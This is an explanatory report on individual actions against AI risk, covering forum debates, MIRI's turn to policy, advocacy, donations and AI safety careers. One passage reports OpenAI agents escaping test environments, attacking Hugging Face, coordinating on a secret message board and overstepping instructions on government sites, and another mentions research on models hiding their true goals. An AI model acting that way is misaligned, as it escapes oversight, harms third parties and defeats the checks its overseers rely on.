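# What individuals can do about AI risk now, and how it compares with long-term alignment research

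## What was asked, and what does the question assume?

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, policy staff, funders, campaigners and forum writers who work to prevent this. Many of them do alignment research, the technical work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Others brief legislators, give money to political candidates, organise protests or publish warnings. Some of this work requires years of training. Other tasks can be done in an afternoon, and people in the community disagree about how much these help.

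A newcomer asked this question on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. It was a comment on Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay*, an essay on coping with dread, posted on 19 February 2023. Sabien thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child's twelfth birthday. He copes by counting it as success if he does his best, since he does not fully control the outcome.

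The newcomer began by asking, "Is there actually a discussion somewhere of what we can do?" The newcomer had only ever seen people discuss alignment, and considered it a long-term strategy that was a poor use of resources right now but would be worthwhile if humanity got through the next several years. The newcomer compared the situation to a war, where it is normal to feel devastated but people eventually have to work together and find the most strategic move without panicking.

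One reader, not quite sure what the newcomer wanted, pointed to two of the forum's topic tags. One covers AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, treaties and company rules that govern how people build and use AI. The other covers field-building, meaning recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety. The reader worried that people who take up those subjects often do so in a way that misses "the real problem" and won't help. The reader also found the complaint about long-term strategies confusing, since most things worth doing take some investment in skills first. Smaller projects exist, but telling which ones help takes a lot of background knowledge.

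The newcomer hadn't known about the tags and suspected that this was part of the problem. They explained that only the technical side of alignment seemed long-term, and that recruiting and educating people was good even now. In the short run, they expected public opinion and government to matter much more. They also asked what the reader meant by missing the real problem, but nobody in the thread answered.

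The question deserved an answer because a campaign can achieve its goal without reducing the danger. For example, a thousand letters might persuade a legislature to require a label on every AI-generated picture, but the risk of extinction would stay the same.

### Taking the question apart

The comment conflates three questions: whether a discussion of what to do now exists, whether any actions are worth taking now, and whether those actions are better than long-term alignment research. Answering yes to one leaves the others open.

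The record shows that the discussion existed. LessWrong's *AI Governance* tag page, which the reply pointed to, goes back at least to August 2020 and lists an April 2022 post on containing AI that has drawn 138 comments. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* still repeated the complaint, and a reader replied that governance and outreach already made up something like 15% of submissions to the site.

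None of that talk makes an action worth taking. Sabien's essay uses the term "fabricated option" for a choice that looks available but never was. Writing to a legislator about AI may have a real chance of making a difference or may be a fabricated option, however sincere the writer is. Another commenter under the essay reported a small success. The commenter's parents, both 65, had dismissed AI risk for more than five years until the 13 pages on AI in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* convinced them that the problem was serious. This took no technical training, but it is only two people, and the commenter doesn't say whether they went on to do anything about it.

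Comparing such actions with research is harder, because an action can be worth an afternoon and still be the wrong thing to build a career on. One distressed commenter under the essay had decided to leave the forum, and advised anyone who wasn't going to solve alignment to consider leaving too. For a reader who wants to help, that advice is good only if nothing besides research is useful, and the newcomer doubted that.

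### What the newcomer took for granted

The case for putting politics first depends on timing. The newcomer assumed that the dangerous period falls within several years and that technical research helps mostly after that. If the danger is decades away, researchers have time. If this year's research already makes this year's systems safer, then research is also a short-run strategy and no longer differs from politics in this respect. People disagree about how slowly research produces results.

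The comment also assumes that research and political work compete for the same resources, which is only sometimes true. A donor can't give the same $1,000 twice, and a graduate who spends five years on a doctorate in machine learning can't spend them in a legislator's office. But a schoolteacher who writes a letter on Sunday takes nothing away from research, because the teacher was never going to do any. The newcomer partly recognized this, remarking that public and government attention could bring a lot of resources to alignment. On that view, politics is partly a way of getting resources for research, so it's slightly odd to ask which of the two wins.

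The "we" in the question refers to the AI safety community, which has no central body to assign its people and money. Its members can only decide where to put their own time and money. So a person can consistently believe that research deserves most of the community's budget and that they should spend their own next free hour writing a letter. "What should we do?" and "What should I do?" can have different answers, and much of the vocabulary in this debate exists to distinguish the two questions.

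### The vocabulary

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "Permanent" is the most important word in this definition, because humanity can recover from most disasters, including terrible ones, as a farmer who loses a harvest can sow again in spring. After an existential catastrophe, humanity would be like a farmer who has eaten the seed corn and can get no more.

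*Alignment research* is the attempt to close the gap between what an AI system's training rewards and what its developer wants, or at least to notice the gap in time. The gap can arise because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour. Similarly, if a mother offers her child a dollar for every book the child finishes, the child may pick the thinnest books on the shelf, which earns the money but isn't quite what she wanted.

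*AI governance* is to AI roughly what driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance are to cars, while alignment research is closer to the design of the brakes. LessWrong calls technical alignment necessary but by no means sufficient for AI that benefits society at large. *AI governance*, a page on the forum of the effective altruism movement (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good), says the field ranges from global coordination on regulation to incentives for companies to be more cautious in their research. It also lists long-term AI policy work among the "priority paths" of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Governance is therefore not inherently more short-term than research, since it includes both writing to a senator and spending a decade becoming the official who drafts the rule.

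*Timelines* are estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work; "short" here means within about five years. The best plan depends on how much time is left, just as a runner rests and checks their shoes two weeks before a race but builds up mileage with a year to go. Much of the disagreement between strategists is about timelines.

*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. If a raffle sells 1,000 tickets for a single prize of $500, each ticket has an expected value of

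$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \$500 = \$0.50,$$

so at a dollar it is a bad buy, unless the buyer likes raffles. Raise the prize to $5,000 and the same ticket is worth $5. This is why people who think that humanity's survival is at stake will take a tiny change in its probability seriously. The arithmetic is easy. What makes it treacherous for AI risk is that nobody knows how many tickets are in the drum, and somebody who guesses a thousand where the truth is a billion will get a very confident wrong answer.

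*Marginal* means concerning the next dollar or person, given what others already spend or do. A food bank with full shelves and no driver gains almost nothing from another tin of beans and a great deal from someone with a van, even if the beans already on the shelves were the most useful donation it ever received. Similarly, research could be the most valuable thing the AI safety community does and still be a poor use of the next dollar. Neglected political work could also be a poor use of that dollar if nobody knows how to spend it well.

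*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with an action and what would have happened without it. If three people see a car crash and each phones for an ambulance, the third call makes no difference, even though the caller was right to make it. Research and political work can both have less impact than they appear to for the same reason. A researcher who takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled adds little, unless that candidate then does something useful elsewhere. A donor adds little to a campaign that would have raised the money anyway.

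### Two meanings of "near-term"

People use "near-term" in two senses that are easy to confuse. It can describe an action that a person can start soon, or a harm that is already happening, such as hiring software that rejects qualified applicants or a fake video that ruins someone's reputation.

In this report, a near-term action is something a person can start within weeks and that could affect AI risk within about two years, such as a donation, a letter to a legislator or a protest. "Near-term" refers to the timing of the action rather than the harm, so a letter about systems that nobody has built yet counts. A ten-year academic study of biased hiring software is too slow to count, even though applicants are losing jobs because of that software today.

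"Long-term" can be misread in the same way. When the newcomer called alignment a long-term strategy, they meant that the work takes a long time to produce benefits. A hasty reader could think they meant that the danger is far off, but someone who worries about getting through the next several years believes nearly the opposite.

### The question in late 2026

Those several years are now partly over, and the danger has become less hypothetical. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. The agents coordinated the attack on a secret messaging board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which cites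 an analysis by the independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second pause in three months, and the Norwegian Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*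 reports that the company expects to need more. A leading developer can therefore stop, at least temporarily, which makes it more urgent to know whether outsiders can influence when it does. The pauses are weak evidence that they can. OpenAI made both decisions after its own agents had misbehaved. Teknisk Ukeblad also describes pressure on developers from politicians and technical experts to slow down, but the order of events doesn't show how much that pressure influenced the decisions.

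## Has the AI safety community discussed what can be done now?

Yes, by the end of 2022, forum writers had argued at length about how to change the AI industry, how to delay dangerous AI and why so few people had tried. But most of them were addressing people in or near AI research, and someone outside the field with a few spare hours would have found little to do. Part of the community made governments and the public a top priority only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI risk a common topic.

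### Persuading the industry

In 2022 a LessWrong writer argued for working on the AI industry rather than on the technical problem. If someone solved alignment tomorrow but the solution needed 10% more computing power for every model, some developers might skip it. So people have to persuade the industry that safety is worth some trouble, and if they can't do that now, a finished solution may not help them much. The writer also gave an estimate that safety made up 2% of AI research. If that was roughly right, researchers could double the effort by spending another 2% of their time on safety.

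The writer wanted to reach researchers and executives first and kept public campaigns as a fallback. The writer thought lobbying would probably produce poorly targeted bans with many loopholes and annoy the developers the community most needed to convince. One commenter doubted that even complete success with the developers would be enough, because computing power would still get cheaper and someone would eventually build an unsafe system in a basement. The writer agreed that someone would still have to solve alignment, so persuasion could only provide more time to do it.

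### Buying time

"Buying time" means work meant to delay dangerous AI so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Its best-known defence is *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, published by Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez in November 2022. Until shortly before then, they had encouraged nearly every technical person they met to work on the core of the alignment problem. They guessed that about 20% of alignment researchers were buying time, and they wanted about 50%.

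Their main reason was that a delay helps everyone in the field at once. Suppose a researcher has $n$ years left before dangerous AI arrives. They can spend those years on research, or they can spend them delaying the danger by $m$ years for a field of $p$ equally good researchers. Delay is the better choice if

$$m \times p > n.$$

With ten years left and 300 researchers, the researcher needs to win a delay of only 10/300 of a year, or about 12 days.

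Linch, a commenter under the cross-posted copy, thought that buying twelve days would be very hard. Linch had heard that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI, which would make buying time 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research. Someone who spent ten years cancelling out the work of one average developer would slow a field of 30,000 by about three hours. Three more hours for each of 300 researchers adds up to a tenth of a year of research, whereas the same person could have done ten years of research.

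So the case depends on whether one person can delay far more than one person's worth of progress. They probably can by persuading the head of a leading company to postpone a release, but probably not by arguing with a single engineer. Larsen and colleagues had high hopes for a project to build tests for dangerous behaviour, because an alarming result just before a launch might make several companies slow down. They roughly estimated that an hour of a researcher's time would yield between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. They were already revising that estimate, and it's hard to put much weight on either their figure or Linch's.

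They also thought that a year of delay would be worth much more just before dangerous AI arrives, when the field has the most researchers and they know what the dangerous systems will look like. By then, AI assistants might make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as productive as one in 2022. A general slowdown today would have fewer of these advantages.

Larsen and colleagues wanted the best researchers to stay in alignment research. They thought that an exceptional researcher might be worth more than 50 or 100 median ones, so a median researcher could do more good by saving exceptional researchers time. They advised people to try alignment research for 6 to 12 months and then move to other work if they showed no sign of being exceptional. But they admitted that nobody could tell which of the top 10% of junior researchers would prove exceptional, which makes the advice hard to follow.

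A delay that slows only the careful developers may also let a careless one overtake them. Larsen and colleagues guessed that the more careful companies were over six months ahead, and Larsen considered the risk of losing that lead the strongest argument against buying time.

The intended audience made this work difficult for newcomers. The sequel, *Ways to buy time* (2022), lists seven kinds of work, such as talking to AI researchers, demonstrating failures in existing models and finding flaws in alignment proposals. None involves voters or legislators. People without technical training could organise meetings and support those talking to researchers. Larsen and colleagues admitted that they knew the governance community less well than the technical one and had thought even less about government. One critic replied that about half of the proposals would do harm if done badly, and that the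 best way to do the rest was to join a safety or governance team at an AI company.

### Why many people avoided politics

The most detailed objection to the original post came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Habryka thought buying time might be the best use of his own life, but he expected the world to get a lot worse if many people followed the post's advice. He expected a community that spent most of its time on advocacy to lose its judgement quickly, because people who want political influence are tempted to exaggerate or lie. He also thought outreach could speed up AI development, since some ambitious people who hear that AI will soon be immensely powerful will want to build it so that they have a say in how it's used.

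One reader asked why the community couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win power and go back to its principles once the world was safe. Habryka replied that people who give up some of their sanity also care less about keeping the rest, so each compromise makes the next one easier. He added that others would try to redirect the community's billions of dollars and thousands of bright young people for their own ends.

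His argument is a good reason to be careful about who campaigns and how honestly they do it, but a weaker reason not to write to a senator. His AI examples came from the community's dealings with companies and machine learning researchers, so they are limited evidence of how legislators respond to a letter.

Another obstacle was that people found it awkward even to talk about slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, agreed with another writer that there had been a quasi-taboo on the subject. Many safety researchers had friends who were developing AI, and asking for slower progress could feel like betraying them. Others expected governments to refuse. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, who thought regulation would fail because politicians and voters like new technology. He feared the attempt would also make AI researchers see safety people as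 "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Grace answered that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be careful is hardly a betrayal. She added that someone outside the AI safety community could ask them instead. She also saw a double standard in people who happily tried to design a safe superhuman mind but dismissed an international agreement as too ambitious.

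She pointed out that societies often hold back useful technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have also held back human cloning without explicitly agreeing to. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody expected that developing the first strep vaccine would let them dominate the world. But these examples are evidence against the idea that people always build whatever they can.

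Unlike most of the earlier proposals, some of Grace's suggestions were things the schoolteacher could do, such as writing opinion pieces and science fiction, and helping people who were already worried to organise. Grace didn't think that persuading people was especially hard, and mentioned conversations with strangers, Uber drivers and her therapist. These conversations are weak evidence, because a driver has good reasons to agree with a passenger even without being persuaded.

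### Would somebody else build it anyway?

Fear of losing a race was another reason to write off political action. If the United States slows down, the argument goes, China or a less careful company will build the dangerous system instead. Grace tested this with a simple game between two sides that can each build advanced AI or hold back. Building costs one unit. A side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides ten. Your expected payoffs are then:

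| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

Each side is better off doing what the other does, whether that is building or holding back. This makes it extremely valuable for each side to convince the other that it will hold back, which is what treaties and inspections are for.

The answer changes with the danger. If $p$ is the probability of catastrophe, then building alone is worth

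$$-1 - 10p + 10(1-p) = 9 - 20p,$$

which is better than nothing only if $p$ is below 45%. Below that level you should build whatever the other side does, as in an ordinary arms race. Above 90% you should never build, even if the other side does.

Grace reports that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction at only 5 to 10%, well below the 45% threshold. But she made up the payoffs behind that threshold, and she says the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss is 100 units instead of ten, the threshold drops to about 8%, which is within the survey's range. The model is far too crude to guide government policy, but it does show that a rival's existence isn't enough to prove that racing is sensible. The race argument therefore can't rule out political work by itself.

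A reader who had been hesitant about an early draft of the essay later recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time it came out. The reader disliked that some people pursuing this goal had begun to rely on complaints about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, which would count against a great many technologies. Allying with people who have those complaints might be worthwhile, but the reader thought it was hard to do so without mixing up your own beliefs with theirs.

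### Karnofsky's playbook

By mid-2023, Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, was treating rules for AI companies as one of the main ways to reduce the risk. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) recommended alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security, which here means stopping thieves from stealing powerful models. He thought standards and security still got little emphasis.

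He called it a playbook because he didn't think humanity needed a single plan in which every step succeeds. He saw a real chance of avoiding disaster even if the safety community barely grew, and he picked measures that would each help a little on their own. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain will find this far too relaxed. On his view, most people can choose between these kinds of work based on which suits them best.

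Karnofsky expected voluntary safety standards to start modestly and later shape regulation. In his scenario, a few companies promise not to release a model with certain dangerous abilities unless outsiders have checked its security and alignment. Once several have promised, a company that refuses looks odd and has more trouble attracting staff and customers, partly because campaigners draw attention to it. When a government later decides to regulate, it hires the people who wrote and checked the voluntary rules and copies their methods. Karnofsky conceded that companies could find ways around such rules and that careful developers might lose ground to careless ones, but he thought even rules with loopholes would change behaviour.

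His support for careful AI companies was more controversial, as he acknowledged. Many of his readers thought any such company speeds up dangerous AI, and he called supporting them the option with the greatest potential for harm. He also disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic and that she owned significant stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This conflict of interest matters less for his argument for standards, which would restrict those companies too.

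Karnofsky's ideas soon spread beyond the forums, and in July 2023 80,000 Hours published a long interview about them, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). But the playbook was mainly a guide for people choosing a career or directing an organisation. Karnofsky included campaigning as a way to put pressure on companies, not as a separate kind of work.

### MIRI changes course

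The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed its priorities more clearly than any other organisation. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It began a new push in technical research in 2017, but by the end of 2020 its leaders thought the push had largely failed.

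MIRI (2024) announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research from then on. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and saw public communication mainly as a way to achieve that. It had made the change during 2023 because its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had become more hopeful about governments.

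Events in 2023 had encouraged them. Yudkowsky's article calling for a shutdown of AI development was the most visited page on *TIME*'s site for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, was a guest and hadn't expected so much interest.

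All of this is evidence that powerful people were listening, but not that they would act, and Bourgon didn't claim it was. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. Someone who has more hope for research won't find that reasoning persuasive.

Some people close to MIRI had more hope. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, recorded her dissent in a footnote to the announcement. She thought that in the medium to long term MIRI was better placed to do research than to campaign. She also expected more from giving technical evidence to government advisers and company leaders than from major regulation in the next one to three years. A commenter objected that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their failure is little evidence about whether the problem is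 solvable. Another commenter worried that if MIRI told the public that alignment was hopelessly hard and researchers then seemed to make progress, people might stop believing its other warnings.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. In May, MIRI (2024) gave its communications team the goal of convincing major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Expanding that team became a major focus. In a December comment on Roko's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of the team wrote that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". Around the same time, MIRI (2024) had enough reserves to fund the new strategy for about two years.

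The newcomer may have asked too early to see any of this. Sabien's essay appeared in February 2023, a month before the *TIME* article and almost a year before MIRI announced its decision. A year later, somebody could have answered by pointing to MIRI, which had moved from alignment to politics for much the same reason the newcomer gave.

### How large a share was it?

The figures for how much of the community worked on something besides alignment are rough. Larsen and colleagues' 20% for late 2022 was an impression, and it covered only alignment researchers, leaving out people who worked on governance full time. They also defined buying time broadly, counting some technical papers because these might persuade companies that alignment is hard. One example was a paper showing that an AI system can seem to learn one goal while really learning another. Many researchers would call that alignment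 research, and the share would be smaller under a stricter definition.

Governance staff are at least as hard to count. One forum writer's count left out most professors, as well as government employees, because the latter aren't supposed to advocate particular policies. It included doctoral students with full-time research jobs. Someone who leaves a think tank to write AI rules for a ministry would drop out of this count, even though they may have more influence in the new job. None of these figures covers how donors divide their money between research, policy and advocacy.

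The most useful number for estimating what a newcomer would see is still the reader's guess of 15% for governance and outreach on LessWrong, though it dates from April 2025, two years after the newcomer's comment. If the guess is about right, someone who opened five posts at random would have a $0.85^5$, or 44%, chance of finding nothing on either subject. But people don't read forums at random, and a newcomer who follows links from one technical post to the next could easily go much longer without finding anything on them.

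## Which actions are open to an individual now?

PauseAI, a volunteer group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful AI, sorts its suggestions by how much time people have. Its *Get Involved* lists signing a petition for people with five minutes, emailing a legislator for those with an hour and attending a protest for those with a day. People who want to give the cause most of their time can apply for a small grant, a stipend or a paid job.

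The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* is a guide to conversation that also mentions writing to elected representatives. Two forum writers have drawn up lists for ordinary readers. One, who worked at MIRI, thought anyone unsure what to do next should talk to someone about AI risk. The other included work an amateur can do at home, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities or summarising scattered research.

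All of the sources recommend talking about AI risk. PauseAI and both forum writers also recommend protests and donations, though nobody suggests donating to political candidates. The writer who suggested home research left out contacting politicians, although it's one of the easiest actions on the other lists. PauseAI mentions alignment research mainly to steer beginners away from it. PauseAI's *Take action* advises people just starting out in alignment to consider advocacy instead, unless they are extremely skilled, because they won't have time to build a useful research career without a pause.

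The lists conflict over jobs at AI companies. PauseAI tells people not to take them, while the writer who suggested home research counts safety research at a company like Anthropic among the best careers. PauseAI also wants people who already work in AI to raise the risks with their managers and encourage anonymous reporting, which can only work while some worried people stay.

The table below combines these lists and adds political donations. The delays in the last column are rough guesses at the shortest plausible route.

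| Action | Time or money | Who can do it | How it is meant to lower risk | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing jobs | Months of preparation, then full-time work | People who can afford a risky job search; some posts require citizenship, a degree or a move | The new employee does research, drafts rules or runs an organisation that lacked staff | Months in operations or policy, often longer in research |
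| Volunteering | From a few minutes a week; 5–10 hours to lead a group | Almost anyone | Volunteers recruit others until politicians notice the group | Weeks for a bigger group, a year or more for a law |
| Donating to charities | Any sum | Anyone with spare money | The money pays for research or advocacy that would otherwise not happen | Months |
| Donating to candidates | Any sum up to the legal limit | In the US, citizens and permanent residents | Supporters of AI safety laws win seats and pass them | After the next election |
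| Contacting legislators | Up to an hour for an email, a few hours for a call or meeting | Anyone with a representative | Legislators learn that voters care and support stricter rules | Months |
| Protesting | About a day | Anyone who can get there | Crowds and press coverage put pressure on companies and governments | Same-day coverage, months for a decision |
| Talking to people you know | Up to an hour | Anyone | The listener takes one of the other actions | Days, if the listener acts |
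| Speaking out inside an AI company | An hour with a manager, or possibly the job itself | Employees | Managers delay a risky release, or outsiders learn of the danger | Days |

Six of these eight actions reduce risk only if a politician or an executive makes a different decision. Jobs and charitable donations can also help through research, though an AI company still has to use the results.

### Talking to people you know

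The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and public advocacy, summarizes the subject in two claims: many experts believe we'll soon create AI far smarter than people, and there's a good chance we won't be able to control it. It suggests saying "human extinction" rather than "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" rather than "alignment".

It also advises people to listen first, because the other person's worries may lead naturally to AI risk. Someone who fears losing their job to AI may really fear losing control over their life, which resembles what safety researchers fear for humanity. It's easy to take this too far, however, because a cashier who agrees that self-checkouts are bad hasn't agreed that AI might kill everyone.

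PauseAI and the centre give opposite advice about caveats. PauseAI tells supporters to be bold and save caveats until someone asks, so they don't sound unconcerned. The centre tells them to avoid hyperbole and admit what they don't know. Neither cites a test of its advice. PauseAI is right that constant hedging can hide real alarm, but a listener who later learns that experts disagree may feel tricked. You can avoid both problems by saying that you think AI might well kill us and that some experts think you're wrong.

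A conversation helps only if the listener acts on it. Suppose twenty hour-long conversations lead to one letter to a legislator. The speaker could have written a letter in an hour, although a second letter from the same person probably adds less than one from somebody new. The conversations seem much more worthwhile if the listener goes on to persuade others or knows someone in government, so the choice of listener matters more than the number of listeners.

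### What volunteers do

After someone signs up with PauseAI, a member of the onboarding team invites them to a one-to-one call. The new volunteer then joins or starts a local group, or joins an online team. PauseAI has teams that welcome newcomers, write publicity and build software. Local organisers recruit people, share out tasks, plan events and arrange meetings with congressional offices. Most of this is ordinary office work, so people who know little about AI can do it.

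Leading a group is a bigger commitment. In 2025 PauseAI US, a separate organisation, sought leaders who could give 5 to 10 hours a week and knew something about AI governance. *Local Group Leader*, a listing for the same role, calls for strong experience of grassroots organising and lists 20 US cities as locations. A beginner would normally have to get that experience first, by joining an existing group or running a small one.

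The AI protest movement is still small. In February 2026 PauseAI UK helped organise a march of around 300 people in London, which it calls the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half of the marchers came through Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes. With so few people involved, one reliable organiser can make a visible difference to a city's group, far more than one extra marcher makes to the crowd.

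Volunteering can also lead to a job. The MIRI employee who wrote one of the lists first worked for about eight years as a reliability engineer in the oil and gas industry. The writer gave feedback on AI safety websites, then led study groups, and later joined MIRI. This experience also helped when the writer applied to teach for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. The example shows that this path is possible, but people who tried it and failed are less likely to write about it.

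### Giving to charities

The forum writer who suggested home research estimated that the world spends about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. A $1,000 donation is a hundred-thousandth of that. But some funding requests on Manifund, a website where people raise money for AI safety work, are for only about $10,000, and the same donation would cover a tenth of one.

Small donors may be able to fund things that large ones miss. According to Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which doesn't fund certain kinds of project. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and they pass up promising projects because they don't have time to assess them. Donors who work in other fields have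 even less time, so unless they know a project or its staff well, they need a lot of luck to find a good one that the professionals missed. The alternative is to give to a fund and let its managers choose.

Money also can't fix every shortage. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that individual donors can make a difference, and gave METR as an example. METR had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. A donation helps there only if METR can find suitable people to hire, and many organisations in the field are struggling to do so.

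### Changing jobs

Todd thinks that people can move into operations, communications or policy in a couple of months, even without a background in AI. An adviser at 80,000 Hours estimates three months for people who are efficient and driven. The adviser suggests about half an hour of reading a day, a few weekend projects to find out what you're good at, conversations with people in the field, and many applications. Both work for an organisation that encourages people to make this move, and the adviser's evidence comes mostly from those who succeeded, so the move will probably take most people longer.

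Research has the most training programmes of any route and some of the fiercest competition. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers can apply for some research jobs immediately, even without experience in machine learning. People who want to lead research are better placed if they can get into a top-ten doctoral programme in the subject, though a doctorate takes years. Many others start with a fellowship, a short paid placement with a mentor. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

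MATS, the best-known of these programmes, lasts 12 weeks. For summer 2026 it offered a $15,000 stipend, housing, meals and $12,000 of computing. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 (roughly 5%) received offers, according to MATS (2026). Zurek notes that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone couldn't do the work, and it makes sense to apply to several programmes.

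Policy jobs have different barriers. The work is often in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a law or policy degree. Fellowships such as Horizon in the United States and Talos in the European Union prepare people for these jobs. Some people don't need a fellowship. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, an engineer describes expecting to need years of preparation but finding a job three months after leaving the old one. The engineer had to accept some trade-offs and warned that the story might not apply to anyone else.

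Operations staff run an organisation's hiring, payroll, contracts, offices and events. An accountant or lawyer can often move into this work without knowing much about AI. Programme managers usually need to know the field well, and employers have the most trouble filling these roles. Kairos and Constellation (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, report that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while vacancies outside research often attract hundreds of applicants but no more than five who meet the basic requirements. Kairos and Constellation also count about 300 fellowship places a year for work outside research, against 2,000 to 2,500 for research. The 300 include places on the Tarbell programme for journalists and the Frame Fellowship for people who want to communicate about AI in other ways.

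Jobs can be hard to get even when there is a shortage like this. An employer that receives 300 applications and considers three of them suitable is short of candidates, but still rejects 297 people. Kairos and Constellation were also advertising their own solution, the Generator Residency, which was to give 15 to 30 people three months of training in summer 2026. Its organisers hoped to find jobs within a year, by August 2027, for most of the participants who wanted them.

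Employers may have caused some of the shortage themselves. Zurek wrote that hardly any pools of experienced field-builders exist outside the community. When a commenter questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another commenter disagreed, pointing out that environmental, labour and religious movements have been recruiting and organising people for decades, and suspected that AI safety organisations weren't looking in the right places. Experienced professionals can get advice on moving into this kind of work from Successif, High Impact Professionals and Probably Good.

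### Do the training programmes lead to jobs?

The most widely quoted figure comes from MATS, which reports that about 80% of its 446 alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded start-ups. Such figures can include people doing independent research as well as those with jobs. In an earlier survey, Richards (2024) found that 78% of 72 alumni were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship. The other 29% were doing independent research, which may not have paid enough to live on. Only 46% of alumni responded, and those with good career outcomes were probably more likely to do so.

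The 2025 survey is even harder to interpret. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond and treats the results as an upper limit. The breakdown by intake puts 83% to 100% of respondents at AI safety organisations, but the accompanying summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. In one intake, all 18 respondents are listed at leading AI companies and 94% at safety organisations, so either the categories overlap or there is a mistake.

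There is less evidence about fellowships other than MATS. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, Talos and Tarbell. Zurek reads it as also suggesting that about 80% work in AI safety, but doesn't trust the number much. The data leave out anyone who didn't mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, and deciding who counted as working in AI safety was subjective. Clay also found that over 10% of fellows went on to another fellowship. At Talos and ERA, a research fellowship, almost a third did.

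A rough calculation suggests that the 80% rate can't hold for all programmes. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the number of people working full-time on AI safety at about 2,000. If 80% of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows found full-time jobs in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and nearly double in a year. Some fellows are repeat participants, so there are fewer newcomers than this, and the field may be larger than BlueDot estimates. Still, someone entering a less selective programme probably has worse odds of finding such a job than MATS alumni had.

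Introductory courses have lower placement rates. BlueDot Impact has trained over 7,000 people and says hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, then fewer than one in seven graduates work at these organizations. Many of the others may have found work elsewhere or never wanted to change jobs.

None of these figures measures counterfactual impact. A programme that picks the top 5% of applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing, and some would have found similar jobs without it. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills and 30 with strengthening their CVs. The stronger CVs may only have put them ahead of equally good candidates.

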